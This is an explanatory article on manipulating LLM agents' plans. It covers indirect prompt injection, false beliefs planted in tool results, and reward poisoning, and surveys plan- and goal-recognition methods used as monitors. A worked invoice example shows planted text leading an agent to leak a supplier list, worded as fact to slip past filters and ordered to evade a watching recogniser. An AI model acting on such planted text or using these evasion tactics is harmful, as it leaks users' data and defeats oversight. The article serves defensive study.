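# Manipulating what an AI agent plans rather than what it is told

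## How an agent's plan can be changed without changing its instructions

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task for someone by choosing and taking a series of actions, such as opening files, searching the web, sending messages or moving money. Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on text, which picks each action after reading the user's request and any material retrieved by earlier actions. The agent's plan is the sequence of steps for reaching its goal. Some agents write the plan out, while in others it exists only as the actions they take.

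Plan manipulation is any attack that changes an agent's plan without changing the user's instruction. The attacker instead changes what the agent reads, remembers or believes. In the best-known form, indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a web page, email or document, and an agent that reads the text treats it as an instruction. The agent then starts doing something the user never asked for, perhaps alongside the original task. Checking the user's request alone would not reveal the attack.

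Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI in which programs work out sequences of actions, studied related problems decades before LLMs existed. They asked how to infer a hostile agent's plan from a few of its actions, how to arrange an environment so that an agent's intentions show early, and how an agent might plan its actions to mislead an observer. They also had an exact definition of a plan, which helps specify what an attacker changes.

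### A planning problem, and an invoice to pay

Classical planning describes the world as a set of facts, each of which is true or false. Pereira (2020), in *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models*, gives the standard version. A state S is the set of facts that hold at some moment; anything outside the set counts as false. An action a has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. Taking the action turns S into a new state:

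S′ = (S \ deletes(a)) ∪ adds(a)

A planning problem consists of the available facts and actions, an initial state I, and a goal G, which is a set of facts the agent wants to be true. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from I to a state containing G, and each action's preconditions must hold when the agent takes it. Each action has a cost, and a plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs. Classical planning usually sets every action's cost to 1, so the optimal (lowest-cost) plan is the shortest.

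For example, a user wants an office agent to pay a supplier's invoice that arrived by email. The agent has six tools, each with an action cost of 1, and none of them deletes a fact.

| Action | Needs | Makes true |
|---|---|---|
| Open mailbox | nothing | mailbox open |
| Read invoice | mailbox open | invoice read |
| Fetch one supplier | invoice read | supplier record held |
| Fetch all suppliers | invoice read | supplier record held; full list held |
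| Pay | supplier record held | invoice paid |
| Send list | full list held | list sent out |

None of these facts is true at the start. The user's goal is "invoice paid". An attacker outside the firm has the goal "list sent out", because a list of the firm's suppliers is useful to anyone who wants to send the firm fake bills.

The user's goal of paying the bill has two optimal plans, each with four actions: open, read, fetch one supplier, pay; or open, read, fetch all suppliers, pay. The attacker's goal also takes four actions (open, read, fetch all suppliers, send). The two goals do not conflict, because one five-action plan achieves both (open, read, fetch all suppliers, pay, send). The first three actions towards the attacker's goal are also the first three actions of an optimal plan for paying the bill.

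### The loop of an LLM agent

A classical planner receives the whole problem, searches, and returns a complete plan before execution begins. LLM agents mostly work one step at a time. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, Microsoft, 2025) gives the procedure as a short algorithm. The program around the model keeps a conversation history, in which each message has a role showing whether it came from the developer (as standing instructions), the user, the model, or a tool. On every turn, the program sends the model this history and descriptions of the tools. The model returns either a request to call a tool or a final reply. If it requests a call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the history, and queries the model again. A final reply ends the loop.

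In the invoice example, the user writes "pay the invoice that came in this morning". The model requests the mailbox tool, sees that the mailbox is open, and requests the invoice. The invoice's full text comes back as a tool result, and from then on it is part of the input the model uses to choose each step.

Costa and colleagues describe a "basic planner" that adds the latest message to the history, queries the model and makes whatever tool call the model outputs. This loop doesn't store a plan that could be compared with the user's request. The model in effect replans on every turn, and the plan is the resulting sequence of calls. A trained model that produces plans this way, without searching an explicit model of the world, is a learned planner.

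### The plan as a function of goal and context

Both kinds of planner fit one formula. Let g be the goal the user gave and x the context, meaning everything else the planner goes on: the state of the world as reported to it, the actions it believes it has, its memory, the text its tools return. The plan is then

π = P(g, x)

where P is the planner. An attacker who cannot touch g looks for an altered context x′ such that carrying out P(g, x′) also brings about the attacker's goal. Such an x′ can exist because a planner that ignored its context would be useless.

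A classical planner stores its goal separately from its context, so changing the context can't change the goal. False beliefs can still change the plan. Suppose the planner comes to believe that the bank releases payments only to firms whose supplier list it has on file, and that the attacker's address belongs to the bank. "Pay" now seems to have an extra precondition, "list sent out", and the lowest-cost plan becomes open, read, fetch all, send, pay, with a total cost of 5. The agent still reaches its original goal, and its reasoning is sound given its beliefs. A smaller lie, that the tool for fetching one supplier is out of order, leaks nothing by itself but leads the agent to fetch the full list.

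A learned planner gives the attacker a second way to change the plan. The program joins the whole history into one string before the model reads it, so the user's goal and the invoice arrive through the same channel. Role labels identify each part, and developers train models to respect them, but Costa and colleagues class defences based on such training as probabilistic, meaning that they make a hijack less likely but do not rule it out. A line in the invoice asking the reader to forward the supplier list can therefore work as an additional goal. If the attacker instead phrases it as a fact about how the bank operates, it can work as a false belief, and it then contains no command for a filter to catch.

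How much of x an attacker controls depends on the system. Costa and colleagues trust the user's messages, the model, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions. They assume that an adversary can tamper with data that tools fetch from untrusted sources and can observe the effects of some tool calls, which fits the invoice example well. Other attackers control more. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes malicious tool providers that hide instructions in the tool descriptions. The survey also describes documents that corrupt an agent's long-term memory during one session and influence an unrelated session weeks later, when the user's new request and everything the agent reads that day are clean.

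One remedy, which works for some tasks, is to make the plan independent of the data the agent reads. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response solve it whatever the data. A task is data-dependent if at least two possible states of the data require different actions. For example, an agent asked to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app cannot know its steps until it has read the list. Paying an invoice falls between the two. The order of the tools is the same for every invoice, but the supplier's name and the amount have to come from the document, so an attacker can alter the amount without changing any step of the plan.

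### Goal hijack and jailbreaking

Security practitioners call much of this "Agent Goal Hijack". It is the first entry in a list of security risks for AI agents that OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its ranked lists of software security risks, developed with more than 100 contributors and released in December 2025. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide deck by one of the list's leaders, defines the entry as attackers manipulating an agent's natural-language input to alter its intended goals, and adds that "a small planted instruction can flip the entire plan". *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), which announced the list, gives the example of EchoLeak, an attack in which hidden prompts made an office assistant leak data.

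Goal hijack and plan manipulation overlap only partly. Read literally, a definition about altered goals excludes the lie about the bank, which changed the agent's steps but not its goal. LatticeFlow, which turns the OWASP list into tests for deployed systems, describes the risk more broadly, as manipulation of an agent's "objectives, task selection, or decision pathways", which would include the lie. The OWASP list also has separate entries for poisoned memory and forged messages between agents, although either can change a plan without changing the user's instruction.

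A jailbreak, unlike an attack on an agent's plan, gets a model to do something that its training tells it to refuse, and often the user is the one who attempts it. Chu divides an agent into seven layers and places jailbreaking in the lowest, the foundation model, and reasoning and planning in a separate cognitive layer above it. Chu separates them because attacks that look alike as "adversarial inputs" may need defences in different places. Chu also presents a theorem that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack localised at another. The theorem covers only localised attacks, whereas the planted invoice comes in through a tool result and does its damage in the plan, and Chu grants that attacks cross layers. The distinction is still useful because the office agent is allowed both to fetch a supplier list and to send an email, so a model that refuses every forbidden request could still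 send the list. Chu makes the general point that harm to agents' users can arise from a combination of authorised actions, none of which is harmful alone.

### From two parties to three

If single actions look innocent, a defender has to judge the sequence, and older research on plan and goal recognition can help. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) defines plan recognition as the task of identifying an agent's possible goals and plans from its observed actions. Goal recognition is the narrower task of identifying the goal alone. In both, an observer, here called the recogniser, watches an agent whose goal it does not know. Pereira states the goal recognition problem as a set of actions and facts, an initial state, a list of candidate goals that includes the true one, and a sequence of observed actions. The recogniser has to pick out the true goal.

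Plan manipulation involves an agent, an attacker and a recogniser that watches the agent's calls. The agent is honest in that it tries to do what it takes its task to be. The attacker acts only by shaping the agent's context and may never use a tool directly. The recogniser usually knows the user's goal already, because the user typed it, so it must judge whether the agent's actions still serve that goal rather than answer the older question of which goal the agent has. The attacker's goal may not be on any list of candidate goals. A stray action does not prove an attack, because LLMs misread intentions and make needless tool calls even when all the data are trustworthy, as Costa and colleagues point out.

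Planning researchers studied a three-party problem before LLM agents were common. *Models of Intervention* (Weerawardhana, Whitley and Roberts, 2022) describes a user who pursues a desirable goal, a competitor who quietly sets up the conditions for an undesirable outcome, and an observer who must decide whether to allow each action. In one example, an attacker sends a phishing email, and the user follows the link and gives away the password during routine work. The user never wanted that outcome, so identifying what the user wants is not enough to detect the attack. In a small grid example, two of three equally short routes cross a pit the user cannot see, and a recogniser that compares the costs of the two outcomes has no basis for a decision until the user is in the pit. The five-step invoice plan has the same structure because it achieves both goals.

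In their setting, the user's intention stays fixed, and the observer sees the competitor's actions in the world alongside the user's. With an LLM agent, however, a planted instruction can change what the agent is trying to do, and the recogniser may see only the agent's actions.

It also matters whether the observed agent knows about the observer. Kautz, in a formal theory of plan recognition, credits Cohen, Perrault and Allen (1981) with the terms "intended" and "keyhole". Pereira defines these and a third:

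- In intended recognition the agent knows that someone is trying to recognise its plan and usually cooperates, for instance by reporting its actions.
- In keyhole recognition the agent is unaware of the recogniser, or does not care about it.
- In obstructed recognition the agent knows and deliberately gets in the way.

A hijacked LLM agent can fall into more than one of these categories. If its developer has it announce its plan to a monitor, recognition is intended, at least until the attacker influences the announcement too. If the agent works without announcing its plan, recognition is keyhole as far as the agent is concerned. But the attacker may know about the recogniser and choose the planted text to evade it, which makes recognition obstructed even though the agent is hiding nothing. In the invoice example, the attacker can ask the agent to send the list after the payment. By the time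 of the payment, the recogniser has observed open, read, fetch all and pay, which is a complete and optimal plan for the user's goal, and the agent has not yet made the send call. Albrecht and Stone report that the vast majority of plan recognition methods assume the keyhole case, and Pereira's methods do too.

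## Recognising the plans of hostile agents, 1986 to 2020

The standard definition of plan recognition comes from Kautz and Allen's *Generalized Plan Recognition* (1986), which defines the task as finding the smallest set of top-level actions that explains everything the observer has seen an agent do. A top-level action is one the agent does for its own sake rather than as a step towards something else, so it works as a goal. Geib and Goldman (2001), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents*, credit this definition with framing almost all later work. They point out that most of that work assumed an observer who sees every action. A hostile agent, such as someone breaking into a computer network, will try to hide some of its actions.

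### The fewest goals that explain the actions

*A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (Kautz, 1991) illustrates the approach with four top-level activities. Hiking includes going to the woods, and hunting includes getting a gun and going to the woods. Robbing a bank includes getting a gun and going to a bank, and cashing a cheque includes going to a bank. If an observer sees someone get a gun, these rules alone don't allow any conclusion about the person's plan, because they list the steps in each activity without ruling out other reasons for taking a step. Kautz therefore adds a closed-world assumption, under which the list of activities is complete and every step belongs to one of them. The observer can then conclude that the person is hunting or robbing a bank.

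If the person next goes to a bank, the remaining explanations are a robbery and a hunting trip with a stop to cash a cheque. Kautz assumes that all the observations belong to a single top-level activity unless there is reason to think otherwise, so the observer concludes that the person is robbing the bank. If the observer knows that this is false, the next simplest explanation is that the person has two unrelated plans, to hunt and to cash a cheque.

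This preference for few goals works badly on the invoice example. After the agent has opened the mailbox, read the invoice and fetched all suppliers, a single goal can explain its actions, either paying the bill or sending out the list. After the payment, paying the bill explains all four actions. The recogniser adds a second goal only when it sees the send call, and by then the list has left the firm.

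The method also ignores how common each goal is. Kautz grants that a major strength of a probabilistic approach is that it can represent some plans as more likely than others before there is any evidence.

### Recognition as a story about execution

*A New Model of Plan Recognition* (Goldman, Geib and Miller, 1999) bases a probabilistic method on how an agent carries out its plans over time. The recogniser has a plan library, a tree that gives one or more alternative methods for each goal. Each method has steps, some of which must come before others.

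In their model, the agent first chooses its goals and a method for each. These choices determine the pending set, which contains the actions the agent can take now because it has completed their prerequisites. The agent takes one pending action. That action leaves the set, any actions it has enabled join, and the agent chooses again.

The recogniser works backwards through the same process. It supposes a combination of goals and methods, steps through the observed actions, and rejects the combination if the agent took an action that was not pending at the time. The probability of each surviving combination is the prior probability of its goals multiplied by the probabilities of its methods and of every choice from a pending set. Goldman and colleagues treated all methods for a goal as equally likely, and did the same for all actions in a pending set, but the same model would work with other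 probabilities.

Because the model follows a plan through time, it can use the absence of an action as evidence. In one example, an operator on a space station opens an access panel and starts a generator. Both steps serve two goals, more electrical power and more oxygen, but the oxygen plan also requires starting an oxygen generator. As the operator moves on to other tasks without starting it, the power explanation becomes more likely. Kautz and Allen's method does not allow this inference because it cannot represent an action that has not happened yet.

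In the model, events in the world can also change how likely a goal is. A fall in the oxygen level makes the oxygen goal a better explanation of the same two steps. A monitor for the invoice agent could use this to raise the probability of a hostile goal after the agent reads an email from outside the firm.

### Actions the observer does not see

Geib and Goldman extended this model to agents that hide some of their actions. Their example is a hacker with three possible goals: theft, vandalism and gathering information. To commit theft, the hacker scans the system for weaknesses, breaks in, gains full ("root") privileges, steals data and cleans up the traces. To commit vandalism, the hacker also scans the system and breaks in, then changes a web page. Cleaning up deletes the system's event logs, and this deletion is visible.

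The recogniser can infer hidden actions when it observes an action without the steps that must come before it. Suppose it observes only the hacker gaining root privileges and then changing a web page. No single goal includes both actions, so the hacker is probably pursuing theft and vandalism together. The library requires a scan and a break-in before either action, so those steps must have happened unobserved.

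The other kind of evidence is a change in the world. A hacker may be able to hide the clean-up, but the absence of the logs is still visible. If the recogniser observes a scan, a break-in and then deleted logs, it can infer that a hidden clean-up took place between the last two observations. This works only if each report describes a separate change, so a sensor that reports the same deletion twice would mislead the recogniser unless a filter removes the repeat.

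The full procedure combines these inferences:

1. Take the observed actions and state changes in order.
2. Insert hidden actions, up to a fixed maximum, to make complete sequences called execution traces.
3. Discard any trace that conflicts with the observations or with the library's ordering rules.
4. Compute the pending sets for each remaining trace and the goals that fit them.
5. Assign probabilities to the traces and add them up for each set of goals.

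Geib and Goldman work through a case in which the recogniser observes only a break-in and deleted logs, with at most three hidden actions. Two are necessary, a scan before the break-in and a clean-up before the deletion. The third is optional, which gives nine traces.

| Third hidden action | Traces | Goals that fit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Theft or vandalism |
| A second scan, at various points | 4 | Two goals at once |
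| Gaining root privileges, before the clean-up or after the deletion | 2 | Theft |
| Changing a web page, before the clean-up or after the deletion | 2 | Vandalism |

Theft and vandalism come out equally likely, and a combination of either with information gathering is much less likely.

The maximum number of hidden actions limits how far the hacker can have got. If the maximum is two and the defender has observed one break-in, the hacker has taken at most three actions. Stealing is the fourth step of theft, so it cannot have happened yet. In practice the defender doesn't know the maximum, and Geib and Goldman suggest rerunning the method with larger limits or putting a probability on each. They also assume that every report is true and in the right order, although they note that a hostile agent gives the observer reason to doubt this. Their hacker conceals steps but does not choose steps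 in order to mislead. Planning researchers later took up the problem of agents that do.

The program that runs an LLM agent handles every tool call, so a monitor inside it rarely has to infer missing actions, but a monitor elsewhere may have to. If the firm's mail gateway detects the supplier list going out, it has observed a state change in Geib and Goldman's sense. It can infer that the agent made the send call and, before that, fetched all the suppliers, since the agent could not have sent the full list otherwise.

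### A planner instead of a library

Someone has to write a plan library, and it covers only the plans that person thought of. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) describes a recogniser that doesn't need one. It uses a planning program to work out, from a model of the available actions, what an agent with each candidate goal would do.

A candidate goal stays on the list if at least one optimal plan for it contains the observed actions in the observed order, possibly with other actions in between. To test this, Ramírez and Geffner turn the observations into extra goals that the planner can achieve only by taking the observed actions in order. They then compare the cost of an optimal plan for the original goal with the cost of one for the goal plus these extras. If the costs are equal, the goal stays. In one example, an agent is stacking lettered blocks to spell "year",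 "yeast" or "tray", each of which takes 14 actions. After three observed moves, only "tray" can still be spelled in 14 actions in total, so the recogniser drops the other two words.

On block-stacking problems with about 20 candidate words, the exact method took around 1,200 to 1,400 seconds on average. An approximation that estimates plans without searching for them took less than 0.4 seconds, and the goals it returned overlapped with the exact answer by 74 to 94 percent, depending on how many actions were visible.

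A bigger weakness is the assumption that agents behave optimally. One wasted step can eliminate the true goal, and a wandering agent may eliminate every goal on the list. In 2010 Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a probability. For each candidate goal G and observation sequence O, the planner computes two costs. The first, c(G, O), is the cost of the cheapest plan for G that contains the observations. The second, c(G, ¬O), is the cost of the cheapest plan for G that does not. The cost difference is

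Δ(G, O) = c(G, O) − c(G, ¬O)

They assume that cheaper plans are more likely, with probability falling exponentially as cost rises. The probability of the observations given the goal is then

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ(G, O)))

where β is a positive constant that sets how strongly the agent prefers cheap plans. Bayes' rule combines this likelihood with P(G), the prior probability of the goal:

P(G | O) = P(O | G) P(G) / Σ P(O | G′) P(G′)

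The sum runs over all the candidate goals G′.

Suppose that the invoice recogniser has two candidates, "invoice paid" with a prior of 95 percent and "list sent out" with a prior of 5 percent, and observes the agent fetching all suppliers. Paying the invoice costs 4 with that action and 4 without it, since the agent could have fetched one supplier. The cost difference is 0 and the likelihood is 0.5. Sending the list costs 4 with the action and is impossible without it. The second cost is infinite, the difference is minus infinity, and the likelihood is 1. The posterior probability of the attacker's goal is therefore

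(1 × 0.05) / (1 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.05 / 0.525 ≈ 9.5 percent

The observation nearly doubles the probability of the attacker's goal, but payment is still about ten times as likely. The 2009 method would have left the probabilities unchanged, because the observed action is part of an optimal plan for each goal. The new method distinguishes the goals because the attacker's goal can't be achieved without the action, while payment can.

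The formula uses only the optimal plan that contains the observations and the optimal plan that does not. If a goal had four equally good optimal plans and only one contained the observations, the likelihood would be 0.5, although counting the plans would give 0.25. Adding equivalent ways to fetch a single supplier would therefore not make fetching all suppliers any more suspicious.

Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six sets of problems, including one they derived from a later hacker library by Geib and Goldman. The hacker problems had 15 candidate goals on average, including combinations of up to three attacks on different servers. With an optimal planner, the method always ranked the true goal first, alone or in a tie, even when only 10 percent of the hacker's actions were visible. An average of 1.8 goals tied for first at 10 percent, and only the true goal ranked first at 50 percent.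 However, the hackers in these tests followed optimal plans, and the results depended on the planner. On the block-stacking problems, using a fast planner that stopped at the first plan it found, the method never ranked the true goal first with 10 percent of the actions visible, and did so only 73 percent of the time with all of them visible.

### Counting landmarks

Running a planner twice for every candidate goal can take too long for a monitor that has to respond between two actions. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) presents methods that don't run a planner. They use landmarks, which are facts or actions that every plan for a goal must include. For instance, the agent must open the mailbox before it can pay the invoice.

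The recogniser extracts landmarks for each candidate goal once, by working backwards from the goal through the preconditions of the actions. Finding all of them is as hard as planning, so it extracts only a subset. It then checks which landmarks the observed actions have achieved. If it observes a late landmark, it also counts the ones that must have come before it as achieved, which helps when some actions are missing from the record.

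A goal usually consists of several facts, or sub-goals. The "goal completion" score takes the share of landmarks achieved for each sub-goal g and averages these shares:

score(G) = (1 / |G|) × Σ (landmarks achieved for g / landmarks of g)

Pereira and colleagues give an example with blocks that could spell RED, BED or SAD. After two observed moves, the four sub-goals of RED have shares of 1/1, 3/3, 1/3 and 1/3, which average to a score of 0.67. BED scores 0.54 and SAD 0.58, so the recogniser correctly picks RED.

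A second score gives more weight to landmarks that few candidate goals share. Each landmark's weight is 1 divided by the number of candidates that need it, and a goal's score is the total weight of its achieved landmarks divided by the total weight of all its landmarks. In the same example, RED scores 0.58, BED 0.42 and SAD 0.44, so the correct goal, RED, has a wider lead than under the first score.

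In tests on thousands of problems from 15 domains, the landmark methods never took more than a second. The 2009 approximation by Ramírez and Geffner took up to about 25 seconds, and their 2010 method took up to about 1,200. The landmark methods were also more accurate than nearly all their rivals when Pereira and colleagues let them return every goal within 20 percentage points of the best score. This sometimes produced longer lists of possible goals. The methods did less well when 30 percent or fewer of the actions were visible, because the recogniser then had few landmarks to count.

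In the invoice example, paying the invoice has four landmarks: mailbox open, invoice read, supplier record held, invoice paid. Sending out the supplier list also has four: mailbox open, invoice read, full list held, list sent out. Once the agent has fetched all suppliers, it has reached three of the four landmarks for each goal. Both goals score 0.75, so the recogniser cannot rank one above the other.

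### When the agent knows it is being watched

In the work described so far, the agent chooses its plan without considering the recogniser. Ang, Chan and colleagues drop that assumption in *Game-theoretic Goal Recognition Models with Applications to Security Domains* (2017). An adversary moves through a graph towards one of several targets. At every step, a defender who does not know the adversary's target chooses a target to guard. A short route gets the adversary there quickly but may reveal the target, while a long one gives the defender more time.

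The game is zero-sum, so whatever one side gains the other loses. The defender gains an amount d for every step the adversary takes and a further amount q whenever the guarded target is the true one. The adversary gains a fixed reward on arrival. The adversary does not see which targets the defender guards, but can work out the probabilities. If the defender guards target θ with probability f_θ(s) when the adversary is at location s, a step from s costs the adversary

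d + q × f_θ(s)

on average, and the best route is the one with the lowest total. With d = 1 and q = 10, a four-step route on which the defender guards the true target 90 percent of the time costs 4 × (1 + 9) = 40. A six-step route with a guard probability of 50 percent costs 6 × (1 + 5) = 36, so the longer route is better. A recogniser that expects near-optimal plans would be looking in the wrong place.

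The defender has to choose guard probabilities that hold up against an adversary who reasons this way. Ang and colleagues compute them with a linear program, a standard method for optimising a quantity under linear constraints. Let V(θ, s) be the defender's expected gain from location s onwards if the true target is θ. The program maximises the average of V at the starting location, weighted by each target's prior probability. For each possible move from s to a neighbouring location j, it requires

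V(θ, s) ≤ expected gain on this step + V(θ, j)

The constraint applies to every move, so V cannot exceed what the defender would get if the adversary made its best move. In a small grid with two equally likely targets, where the defender scored 10 for each correct guess and nothing else affected the score, the expected gain was 30, equivalent to three correct guesses before the adversary arrived.

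Ang and colleagues let the defender's choice depend only on the adversary's current location, to keep the program small. This discards the history of earlier moves, which is the main evidence in every other method described here. They argue that the location already carries much of the relevant information, and leave open whether using the history would help the defender.

Like the adversary in the game, an attacker who plants text in an invoice may know how the monitor works but cannot see how it responds. The rest of the game fits less well, because every agent in it is hostile and has one target, whereas the invoice agent also has legitimate work to do. The attacker can also only suggest a route, and the model that reads the invoice may not follow it.

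### Two goals at once

A manipulated agent often completes the user's task and also does something else, as in the five-action plan that pays the invoice and then sends out the list. A recogniser that assumes a single goal has no evidence of anything wrong before the final action. Under Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 test, the first four actions fit an optimal plan for paying the invoice but not one for sending out the list, because sending it doesn't require paying. After the fifth action, the actions fit an optimal plan for neither goal, so the recogniser returns no goals.

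The probabilistic methods can do better if the candidate goals include the combined goal, "invoice paid and list sent out". The table shows the probability of the attacker's goal after each call. Every column starts from a prior of 5 percent for that goal and 95 percent for payment alone. The pending-set column follows the model of Goldman and colleagues, with equally likely methods and choices. The cost-difference columns use β = 1.

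| Latest call | Pending sets, combined goal | Cost difference, sending only | Cost difference, combined goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch all suppliers | 7.3% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Pay | 2.6% | 2.8% | 7.1% |
| Send list | 100% | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The pending-set figures come from counting the agent's choices. Half the time, an agent that only wants to pay chooses the method that fetches all suppliers. An agent with both goals fetches the full list at this point three quarters of the time, because it may do so even if it plans to pay using a single supplier's record. The fetch therefore raises the probability of the combined goal to 7.3 percent. Once the agent holds the full list, paying is the only next step if it only wants to pay, but one of two if it has both goals, so the payment lowers the probability to 2.6 percent. An attacker who asks for the list to be sent last therefore makes the agent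 look more innocent just before the leak. The send call rules out the payment-only goal, because no payment plan in the library includes it.

Cost differences give a less decisive answer. If sending the list is the only alternative goal to payment, the finished sequence contains one wasted action for either goal, so the evidence cancels out. The probability returns to its prior of 5 percent after the leak has happened. Including the combined goal as a candidate raises the final probability only to 8.9 percent, because with β = 1 the formula treats one unnecessary action as fairly normal. With β = 5 it is about 80 percent, but a recogniser that strict will also flag honest agents that make needless calls.

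Allowing several goals, as Geib and Goldman do, keeps the attack among the possible explanations from the start, but it does not make the attack look likely in time to prevent the leak, so the defender has to act on a small probability. At 7.3 percent, pausing the agent to ask the user is worthwhile if a leak would be more than about 13 times as bad as a needless interruption. Leaking a list of suppliers seems to meet that threshold easily, but whether to pause depends heavily on the prior probability of an attack, for which the defender has no reliable figure.

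Landmark scores have particular trouble with combined goals. After the payment, "invoice paid" scores 1, the combined goal 0.875 and sending the list alone 0.75. A threshold of 20 percentage points would keep the combined goal as a candidate, but payment ranks first. Once the agent sends the list, all three goals score 1. Pereira and colleagues prove that the true goal always ranks first, possibly in a tie, when the recogniser observes every action. They exclude cases in which one candidate goal contains another, as is usually true for a manipulated agent, because a smaller goal can then outrank the true one until the agent has moved past it.

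### What the defender has to supply

The methods differ in what they need and in how they expect the agent to behave.

| Method | What the defender supplies | Expected behaviour | Two goals at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kautz and Allen | Complete plan library | Follows plans in the library | Only if one goal cannot explain the actions |
| Geib and Goldman | Plan library, probabilities, limit on hidden actions | Follows the library but may hide steps | Yes, from the start |
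| Ramírez and Geffner, 2009 | Action model, candidate goals | Optimal | If listed as a candidate |
| Ramírez and Geffner, 2010 | Action model, candidate goals, priors | Prefers cheaper plans | If listed as a candidate |
| Pereira and colleagues | Action model, candidate goals | Any plan that reaches the goal | If listed, but may tie with or rank below its parts |
| Ang and colleagues | Graph, targets, priors, payoffs | Best response to the defender | No |

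The list of candidate goals is the hardest of these to provide when there is an attacker. Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues (2024) state in *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* that the problem definition assumes the true goal is on the list. If it is missing, Bayes' rule still divides all the probability among the listed goals. A recogniser with "invoice paid" as its only candidate would give that goal a probability of 100 percent whatever the agent did.

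Listing combinations of goals increases the number of candidates. If a defender lists 10 possible attacker goals, the user's goal can occur with any subset of them, which gives 1,024 candidates and requires 2,048 planner runs under the 2010 method. Assuming the attacker adds at most one goal reduces this to 11 candidates, but the list still omits any goal the defender did not foresee.

Since the defender usually knows the user's goal, they can also check whether the agent does more than that goal requires, without needing a list of hostile goals. Pereira records related work that uses suboptimal steps to detect when an agent abandons a commitment. In the invoice example, however, the first four actions are an optimal way to pay. The send call is the first unnecessary action, so the check has to happen before the program carries out that call.

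The action model can also be wrong. Pereira observes that most recognisers assume a complete and correct model, and develops versions that work with uncertain preconditions or with models learned from data. Even an accurate model can mislead the defender if the agent has false beliefs. For example, an agent that believes the lie about the bank sends the list with payment as its only goal. A recogniser using the true action model would count the send call as evidence that the agent wants to leak the list, and would be right to raise the alarm even though the agent has no such goal.

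## Redesigning an environment to steer plans or expose goals, 2008 to 2024

The agent that believes the lie about the bank has no hostile goal for a recogniser to find, because the attacker has changed only its beliefs about the world. Research on environment design starts from this kind of situation, treating the agent's way of making decisions as fixed and studying how someone else can change those decisions by changing the agent's surroundings. Later work used the same idea for defence, rearranging an environment so that agents reveal their goals sooner.

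### Changing the world to change the plan

*Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) introduced environment design with an example about a child walking home from school. The parents want the child to come home, but the child would rather go to the park and stay there. The parents can't choose the route, but they can offer a limited amount of reward, such as extra television time. They need to place the rewards so that the child's own best plan is one the parents like.

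The example uses a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which an action can have several outcomes, each with a probability, and numerical rewards replace a goal. An agent in an MDP follows a policy, which assigns an action to every state. Zhang and Parkes assume that the child follows an optimal policy, one with the highest expected total reward when later rewards count for less. A linear program can find the rewards that produce a particular policy. Finding the policy that the parents would like best among those they can bring about with the rewards available to them is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

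If the parents don't know what the child likes, they guess, offer rewards that would work if the guess were right, and use the child's response to rule out wrong guesses. In simulations, the best version of this method needed fewer than seven rounds on average. An attacker who can send the same agent many invoices and see which ones work could learn its preferences in a similar way.

In 2009, Zhang, Chen and Parkes, in *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, extended the problem from rewards to any change in the environment. An agent with preferences and capabilities θ acts in an environment e, and the function f(θ, e) gives the set of decisions it might make. An interested party chooses a change Δ, within some limits, which turns e into e′. If G(x, Δ) is the value to that party of decision x after the change, the problem is

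max over Δ of [ min over x in f(θ, e′) of G(x, Δ) ]

The formula contains a minimum because the agent may be indifferent between several decisions, and the interested party cannot count on it to choose the one they prefer. The invoice agent, for example, is indifferent between fetching one supplier and fetching them all. An attacker who wants it to hold the full list could hope it fetches them all, or could break the tie by falsely claiming that the single-supplier tool is out of order.

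That lie does not change the real tools. Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent correctly perceives everything relevant to its decision, but they note that f could take the agent's perceptions as its input instead. Planting a false sentence in an invoice would then count as an environment change. They also assume that the agent does not consider whether someone is altering its environment in response to its behaviour, which seems true of an office agent reading its mail.

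### Poisoning the environment

*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) studies the same problem as an attack on reinforcement learning, in which an agent finds a policy that earns high rewards. The attacker wants the agent to adopt a target policy π† and changes the environment as little as possible to avoid detection.

Let ρ(π, M) be the average reward per step that policy π earns over the long run in an MDP M. An attacker who can alter only the rewards solves this problem:

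minimise ‖R̂ − R‖ subject to ρ(π†, M̂) ≥ ρ(π, M̂) + ε for every other policy π

R is the true reward function, R̂ the poisoned one, and M̂ the MDP with the poisoned rewards. The size of the change, ‖R̂ − R‖, can be measured as the sum of all the alterations, the largest single one, or something in between. The margin ε rules out ties, so an agent that finds the optimal policy has to choose π†.

The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker only has to compare the target policy with its neighbours, the policies that choose a different action in exactly one state. With 100 states and two actions, this reduces the comparisons from about 10³⁰ to 100.

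Their main result is that a reward attack always exists, whatever the target policy, and that standard optimisation methods can find the cheapest one. The cost depends on how much worse the target is than its neighbours in the true environment. For a state s and an action a that the target policy does not take there, the shortfall is

χ(s, a) = max(0, (ρ(neighbour) − ρ(π†) + ε) / μ(s))

where "neighbour" is the policy that takes a in s and otherwise follows the target, and μ(s) is the share of time that an agent following it spends in s. Lowering the reward for each such action by χ(s, a) is enough to make the target policy optimal by the required margin. This attack leaves the rewards for the target's own actions alone. The cheapest attack may change those too and can cost much less.

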